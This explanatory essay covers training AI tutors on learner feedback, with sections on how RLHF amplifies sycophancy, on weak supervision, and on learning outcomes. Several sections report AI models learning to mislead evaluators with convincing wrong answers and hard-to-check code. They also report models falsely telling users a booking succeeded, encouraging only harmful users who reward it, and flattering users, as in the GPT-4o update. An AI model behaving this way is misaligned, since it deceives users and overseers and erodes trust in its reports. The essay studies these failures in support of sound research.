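| 0.25 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 55.9 | 28.0 |
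| 0.1 | 0.4 | Almost 0 | 93.5 | 46.8 |

Gentle training helps with both classes. Harder training almost eliminates the first class's errors, but with the second class it makes the model worse than it was before training. The model learns to agree with the student when the student has said something wrong, and to give the right answer otherwise.

Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when training increases it. Let p be the share of replies that endorse a user's mistake before training. M₁ is the average of exp(score/τ) over those replies, and M₀ is the same average over replies that correct the mistake. Then

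change in the share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / [p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀].

The share rises if M₁ is greater than M₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), it changes slowly when p is near zero, which gives some protection to a model that almost never makes the mistake. If the model in the last row of the table had started with 0.1% wrong answers, it would have ended with about 5% instead of 93.5%.

The formula also explains how training can help at first and then do harm. As τ shrinks, the averages depend increasingly on the few highest-scoring replies. Suppose every correct reply scores 1, while 99% of the wrong replies score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually persuasive, score 2. If 20% of replies are wrong at the start, training with τ = 1 reduces that to 9%, but training with τ = 0.1 raises it to 98%. Nearly all of those wrong replies are the persuasive kind. This overoptimization happens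 even though the reward model gives correct replies a much higher average score than wrong ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common.

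On the other prompts, the same selection made agreement less common. Whether RLHF makes a model more or less sycophantic therefore depends on bias in the comparisons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, reaches the same conclusion and notes that sycophancy increases with model size in some studies but not consistently.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, because someone who holds a misconception will prefer replies that share it. If they are right, students' ratings of replies to their own questions are among the worst to train hard on. A developer could then reduce the bias by having a different student rate the reply, though that wouldn't help with a misconception both students hold.

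### When the example answers are poor too

Learners may write example answers for the model as well as compare its replies. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested what happens when both kinds of feedback are unreliable.

In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for a learner. They trained it on correct answers to half of the questions, then had it write example answers to the other half. They also trained a version of the small model to choose the better of two answers. They then trained a larger model on the examples with SFT, followed by several rounds of DPO on the small model's comparisons. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions while refusing harmful ones. The models had between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters.

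After SFT, the larger model was more accurate than its small supervisor in all four tests, another case of weak-to-strong generalization. But it was much less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers, because it had copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. DPO, which should have corrected those mistakes, helped little or not at all and sometimes made the model worse.

These are the accuracies, in percent, when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one on mathematics. The last row is a method that Ye and colleagues developed, explained below:

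| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO with Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' noise correction | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The noise correction did no better than ordinary DPO, and two other noise-tolerant versions also lost accuracy between the first round and the fourth. Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods suit randomly flipped labels, while a small model's errors come from systematic failures of reasoning. Even the DPO results in the table depended on using only the 15% of comparisons that the small model was most confident about. Training on all the comparisons gave an accuracy of 32% after one round.

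Whether DPO helped depended on the quality of the comparisons. It improved the model when Ye and colleagues used an answer key to choose the better reply, even though SFT had used flawed examples.

They then varied the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. A small penalty worked best when the comparisons were correct, because it allowed the largest changes. It led to overoptimization when the comparisons were unreliable, and only a narrow range of larger penalties then produced any improvement.

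But a large penalty offers much less protection when the reference model has learned from the same unreliable people, because it also keeps the model close to the mistakes it copied during SFT.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger penalties didn't reduce the harm from errors and sometimes increased it. The two results are compatible if the effect of the penalty depends on the kind of error. When errors are systematic, a larger penalty slows the model's progress towards wrong answers as well as right ones. When they are scattered, the majority is still right, so the penalty mainly slows progress towards the right answer.

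### Repairing the examples instead

Ye and colleagues' alternative uses comparisons to improve the example answers and never trains the model to maximise a score. Each round of iterative label refinement has six steps:

1. Split the questions and their example answers into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it didn't see, because it may have memorised the mistakes in its own half.
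4. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the existing example.
5. Replace the example if the annotator prefers the new answer. Change at most 15% of the examples in a round, starting with those where the annotator was most confident.
6. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on all of the revised examples.

Starting afresh lets the model change a great deal between rounds without keeping the errors of earlier versions.

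Suppose there are 100 questions on which exactly one of the existing example and the new answer is right. If the new answer is right on 60 of them and the annotator chooses correctly 70% of the time, the annotator accepts 42 good replacements and 12 bad ones, so the number of correct examples rises by 30. Ye and colleagues say that the annotator only has to choose the better answer more than half of the time. That guarantees an improvement only if the new answers are at least as accurate as the existing ones.

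The method beat DPO in all four tests with small models as supervisors. On mathematics, the share of correct examples rose steadily over the rounds. When Ye and colleagues replaced examples without using any comparisons, performance fell on every task, so the annotator's choices were necessary even though they were often wrong. Changing 5% of the examples per round made progress too slow, while changing more than 15% made it less stable.

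The researchers also tested the method with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 general questions and up to a minute for each comparison. They couldn't look anything up. One worker was asked to explain a random forest, which is a machine-learning method, and described a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker replaced that answer with the model's correct explanation.

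Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model, label refinement again produced better results than DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. This time, however, DPO also improved the model, quickly at first and then levelling off with a small penalty, and slowly with a large one. Ye and colleagues think people could still compare these answers fairly easily, even under time pressure. People in a hurry also make different mistakes from people who don't understand the subject.

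Label refinement can't remove an error that most annotators share. If six in ten learners prefer the wrong answer, 50, to the correct one, 26, they will reject more correct replacements than they accept. The model would then only imitate a dataset with too many wrong answers, whereas training hard on learners' approval can push the model toward whichever wrong answers they find most convincing.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

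Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested that danger with human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests.

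The researchers trained the models with ordinary RLHF and never told them to mislead anyone. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs. They trained one on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

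These are the results, in percent:

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before RLHF | Evaluators' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general votes | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 percentage points in the first row, 9.4 in the second and 14.3 in the third, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After RLHF, evaluators in the first row were wrong more than half the time, so their judgements would, on average, have been misleading feedback for another round of training.

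On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and had an easy-to-find mistake. The program from after RLHF passed only 26.8%, but none of the evaluator's tests exposed a fault. On the reading task, the trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

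When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Most of the harm therefore came from the gap between what was correct and what looked correct to evaluators, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The language models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the study didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill. Beginners might be easier to mislead, but they might also reward simpler tricks that a developer would notice. In experiments on debate, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found a similar effect with an AI judge.

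### Training on users' approval

OpenAI missed such a problem in its April 2025 ChatGPT update, which it later withdrew. The update added users' clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the model's shift towards flattery.

Before the launch, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users. OpenAI had relied on users' approval both in training the model and in judging the result, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a fault that users enjoyed.

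Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the episode, says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, pay more attention to expert testers, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when metrics look good.

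In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Honest reports of the error tended to get poor ratings. Over repeated rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

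The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, and the filter often missed this. Mixing in standard safety data didn't help much either, even at 75% of the training data.

In another set of conversations, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, and only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed, so a developer could easily have missed the problem.

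The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reactions were unrealistic. But the result matters for tutoring because students' messages reveal a lot about what they know. A model could learn to correct students who would notice a mistake and reassure those who wouldn't. An annotator who rates someone else's conversation doesn't give the model this information, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators.

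Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Wu had fifteen models, released in 2024 and 2025, choose the better of two replies, then pressed them to change their choice. Among the thirteen models whose tests had no technical flaw, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Many of the same models objected when Wu calmly told them they had chosen the other reply, so they could usually tell which one they had originally chosen. Some choices were close, so switching wasn't always a mistake.

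### Deciding when to stop

Moderate training is reasonably safe when errors are scattered and the noise rate is below about 30%. Experiments by Gao and colleagues support that limit. Training is also safer when the model already gives the right answer confidently, because Shapira and colleagues' formula then allows only a small shift. Neither condition protects against many rounds of hard training on a predictable error.

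Developers can't tell from learners' feedback when to stop training, because approval can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall. They need some questions with known answers, and a small set will reveal only large changes. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a set that size would probably not have revealed the DPO model's drop of less than 2 points in Ye and colleagues' mathematics test.

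A more sensitive check is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer that the student claims to believe. If the model answers 26 to the neutral version but gives the student's wrong answer, 50, to the other, it has learned to agree. The developer can repeat the check after every round and return to an earlier version of the model when the gap in accuracy between the two versions of the questions starts to widen.

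Shapira and colleagues also derive a way to keep training while preventing the increase. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that works for a given prompt is

penalty = τ × log(M₁ / M₀),

or zero if M₁ is no greater than M₀. In the example of the second class, with τ = 0.1, it would be 0.41 on questions where the student had stated a wrong answer. That exactly cancels the lead that the votes gave to the wrong answer, so the share of wrong answers would stay at 20% instead of rising to 93.5%.

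Earlier work by other researchers found that penalizing agreement reduces sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their version of the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model may learn to evade detection through hints and selective framing. Because the penalty applies only when the user is mistaken, the developer has to know which beliefs are false.

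## Does a learner's approval show that they learned?

A student who works through sums from left to right is stuck on 6 + 4 × 5 and asks an AI tutor for the answer. The tutor replies "26", and the student writes it down and clicks "helpful". The answer is correct and the student found it helpful, so the rating is accurate. But the tutor never mentioned the order of operations, and on the next sum, 2 + 3 × 4, the student writes 20 instead of 14.

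This problem differs from misjudging whether an answer is correct, and methods for removing errors don't fix it. If a thousand students honestly gave the same rating, a reliability estimate would count them all as accurate, and an expert who checked the tutor's answer would find nothing wrong with it.

### Lessons that feel effective

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared what 149 introductory physics students at Harvard learned from a class with what they thought they had learned. For one class, the researchers randomly assigned half of the students to a polished lecture, in which the instructor solved problems while the students filled in the answers. The other half tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the same solutions. The two halves swapped methods for the next class, which covered a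 different topic.

After each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test, which a researcher had written without seeing the teaching materials. Group work raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations but lowered students' feeling of learning by 0.56.

Suppose a developer repeatedly compared a student from a group-work class with one from a lecture. If test scores and feelings of learning both follow a bell curve, the group-work student would score higher in about 63% of pairs, but the lecture student would feel they had learned more in about 65%. A model that started with no preference and was trained on the feelings of learning would choose the lecture more than 99% of the time, given the Bradley-Terry formula and a small penalty (τ = 0.1) for departing from its starting behaviour.

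The students seem to have judged their learning by how smoothly the class went. In interviews, 15 of 17 called the group classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 described frustration or confusion. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively felt they had learned more, by about half a standard deviation. After Deslauriers and colleagues controlled for that opinion, the teaching method made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. When asked what they meant by effective teaching, students mostly described clear, organised explanations that flowed well. Chatbots are good at producing such explanations, whether or not the reader has to think.

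Students' feeling of learning matched their test scores better when they already knew more physics, so beginners' ratings are likely to be the least informative.

Later studies suggest that the mismatch is common but not universal. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based courses. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised trial in which everyone experienced both methods, medical students felt they learned more in the active classes. Perhaps people with a degree and a year of medical school are better at judging their own learning.

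### Help that works until it is taken away

An AI tutor can also make practice go smoothly by doing the work for the student. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without help. The exam problems closely resembled the practice problems.

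The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of help during practice. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a version that gave hints without revealing answers, and its instructions included correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. These are the estimated average scores, in percent:

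| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hints-only chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hints-only version more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

The researchers also surveyed students at the end of each exam. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, users of the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse than students with only books and notes. Users of the hints-only version thought they had done better in the exam, though they hadn't. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time for AI help than the students with only books and notes were.

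These students had just tried to solve similar problems alone, so waiting until after an unaided test to ask for ratings may not be enough to make the ratings accurate. A student sees only their own result and cannot know how they would have done with different help.

Wrong answers were probably not the main cause of the lower exam scores. The ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores, but its effect on exam scores was not significantly worse for the kinds of problems where it had made more of these errors. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. Students' most common first messages included requests for the answer and copies of the question.

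Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, notes that the study covered one subject in one school when chatbots were still new, and measured only short-term results. The hints-only chatbot also used fairly simple instructions, so a better chatbot might have improved exam scores.

### What predicts a "helpful" click

Niousha and colleagues at Berkeley examined which explanations students rated as helpful. They had GPT-4.1 compare each student's program before and after an explanation to judge which of the explanation's sentences the student had acted on and whether each change was correct.

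Acting on the advice was the most consistent predictor of a good rating. The researchers estimated that the odds of a student calling an explanation helpful were about 1.5 times as high if the student had used every sentence as if they had used none. Correct changes and guidance on what to do next also made a good rating more likely. Merely identifying the mistake made a good rating less likely once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

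But together these factors explained very little. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the same probability for every explanation, the full statistical model scored 0.0064. A "helpful" click depends mostly on things the study did not measure, which could include the student's mood, the student's prior knowledge or the difficulty of the problem.

Students' next steps are also an imperfect measure of learning. When the 2024 version of the tutor revealed an answer, students correctly applied 68% of the advice they used, compared with 51% when it did not. For the 2025 version, the figures were 79% and 53%. Niousha and colleagues think students were copying. Rewarding the tutor whenever a student's next program passed its tests could therefore teach it to give away answers.

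The two versions also show that students can act on more advice without applying it more successfully. The 2025 tutor checked for likely misconceptions before it wrote an explanation, and students acted on more of its advice in all five assignments. They applied it more successfully in the first two assignments and slightly less successfully in the fourth, with no significant difference in the third and fifth. The tutors ran in different years, so differences between the two groups of students may have contributed to these results.

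### Choosing between pieces of feedback

A developer might hope to learn more from side-by-side comparisons than from clicks. In Sirnoorkar and Rebello (2025), *Feedback That Clicks*, 1,235 physics students ranked three pieces of AI feedback on an argument they had written about a satellite's energy. The first came from a request the student wrote, the second from one the researchers wrote, and the third from a longer one that also asked for the correct answer, the strengths and gaps in the student's argument, and three suggestions for improvement.

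The third kind was the favorite of 61.4% of students, the second of 29.7%, and the first of 8.9%. But 30.2% ranked the third kind last, so a developer who gave it to everyone would displease a large minority.

Many students valued criticism. When explaining their choices, 69.4% mentioned praise for what was right, criticism of what was wrong or advice on how to improve. One student liked the third kind of feedback because it was the only one that "actually pointed out I was wrong". This is encouraging because it shows some learners reward a tutor for correcting them. However, the students knew which request had produced each piece of feedback and may have expected more from the longer request.

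The best-liked feedback may also suit some students better than others. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (Lee, Bralin and colleagues, 2026), more than a thousand physics students in each of two surveys explained in writing how they had solved a quiz problem. GPT-5.1 then wrote two responses to each explanation, one for a novice and one for an advanced student. Students with consistently below-average results preferred the novice version. Students with consistently above-average results also preferred it, but by a smaller margin.

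The survey cannot show whether Lee and colleagues are right to infer that language models are poor at writing advanced feedback. They cite earlier research in which detailed explanations helped novices but were redundant or even harmful for more experienced learners. Advanced students might therefore prefer the simpler feedback but learn more from the advanced version.

The ratings and choices in these three studies don't measure learning. The Berkeley study measured whether students used advice, while the two physics surveys recorded which feedback students liked and why. To find out which feedback students learned more from, researchers would have to assign it at random and later test the students without help.

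Lee and colleagues also tested AI feedback during a quiz. In earlier semesters, more than half of students answered one question incorrectly, but with the AI's help fewer than 10% did. About 78% of the students said the feedback was helpful. But they had the help while they answered, so these results are like the practice scores in Turkey, where a large improvement did not carry over to the exam.

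### Training a tutor on what learners do next

A developer can avoid relying on approval by rewarding a tutor when learners get later questions right. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, took a step in this direction. At each point in a set of mathematics conversations, they collected replies from a human tutor and three language models. They scored each reply by

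score = λ × chance that the learner's next answer is correct + (1 − λ) × teaching quality.

A separate model, LLMKT, predicted the chance of a correct answer. GPT-4o rated teaching quality on criteria such as whether the reply was accurate, pointed out the learner's mistake and avoided giving away the final answer. The weight λ was usually 0.5.

The second term is there because a tutor can get more correct answers by asking easier questions. Here are two possible replies to a learner who thinks that 6 + 4 × 5 is 50, with invented ratings:

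| Tutor's reply | Chance of a correct answer | Teaching quality | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 4 × 5?" | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| "Which part comes first, and why?" | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

With a λ of 0.8, training would favour the easy question, even though that question does not test the learner's misconception. With a λ of 0.2, training would favour the question about the rule. With a λ of 0.5, the researchers would have left the pair out, because they used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

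They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-4o's replies. They then trained it on the scored pairs with DPO. These are the results on new conversations:

| Source of the replies | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Teaching quality, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama, before training | 43% | 7.20 |
| Llama, imitating human tutors | 47% | 4.73 |
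| Llama, imitating GPT-4o | 47% | 8.93 |
| Llama, imitating GPT-4o, then DPO | 65% | 9.37 |

DPO raised LLMKT's predicted chance of a correct answer by 18 percentage points, and the small model almost matched GPT-4o's teaching quality. But no real student answered the tutor's questions. LLMKT also supplied the training signal, so part of the gain may be overoptimization, meaning that the tutor learned to write replies that LLMKT rates too highly.

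LLMKT is also a limited substitute for students. It predicts a higher chance of success for a reply that led to a correct answer than for one that led to a wrong answer about 76% of the time. The conversations were between crowdworkers playing tutors and GPT-3.5 playing the learners. A simulated learner may respond to a clear hint more readily than a confused teenager would, or make different mistakes. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

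Even with real students, a correct next answer would be weak evidence of learning, because the tutor's hint is still on the screen. A better reward would depend on whether the student can solve a new problem alone, preferably some days later.

### The cost of measuring learning

Such a reward is much harder to collect than a click. In Turkey, the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A simple trial would need about 400 students per version of the tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large with a standard statistical test. Detecting an effect a quarter as large would take about 6,600 per version. Assigning whole classes to a version, as Bastani and colleagues did, usually raises the number further, because classmates tend to have similar results.

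The work for a school is also considerable. In the Turkish study, teachers had to write matching practice and exam problems, independent graders marked the papers, and staff made sure students did not use other websites. The sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum.

A developer could use a trial to choose between a few versions of a tutor, or to check whether the versions that students rate highly also teach them more. If they don't, collecting more ratings won't show which version teaches best. Running a trial for every explanation a tutor writes would be impractical.

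Results from one tutor may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in a college physics course in which an AI tutor almost doubled learning gains compared with classroom lessons. In the Turkish study, two chatbots used the same model, but because their instructions differed, one harmed learning and the other had no detectable effect. The two studies differed in subject, students, tutor and comparison group, so neither shows what AI tutors do in general.

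### Why approval still matters

A tutor that teaches twice as much per session as another still teaches less overall if students give up on it after a third as many sessions. Deslauriers and colleagues make a similar point about active classes, which depend on students' effort. Students who wrongly believe that they aren't learning may stop trying, and a few unmotivated students can hold back the rest of their group.

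A tutor that makes students think can still be popular. In the Turkish study, students with the hints-only chatbot considered practice more useful than the other two groups did. They also spent about two minutes longer per session with their chatbot than students with the ordinary one. A developer going by students' approval would have chosen the better of the two chatbots, but would not have learned that students with only books and notes did just as well in the exam as the hints-only group.

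Teachers can also help students understand why effective learning may feel difficult. In a later physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining the Harvard results. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. The course had no comparison group, so some students might have changed their minds without the talk.

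Ratings are most useful for choosing between tutors that teach about equally well. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) presents a method that learns which of six teaching styles, such as worked examples or guiding questions, a person prefers. It shows two answers to each question, records the person's choice, and uses earlier people's choices to adapt faster to newcomers. In tests with simulated learners, it eliminated 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing styles at random, with loss measured by the learners' preferences.

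The researchers did not measure learning, and they warn that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best. They recommend that a deployed tutor combine preferences with measures of learning and let students see and change the style it uses.
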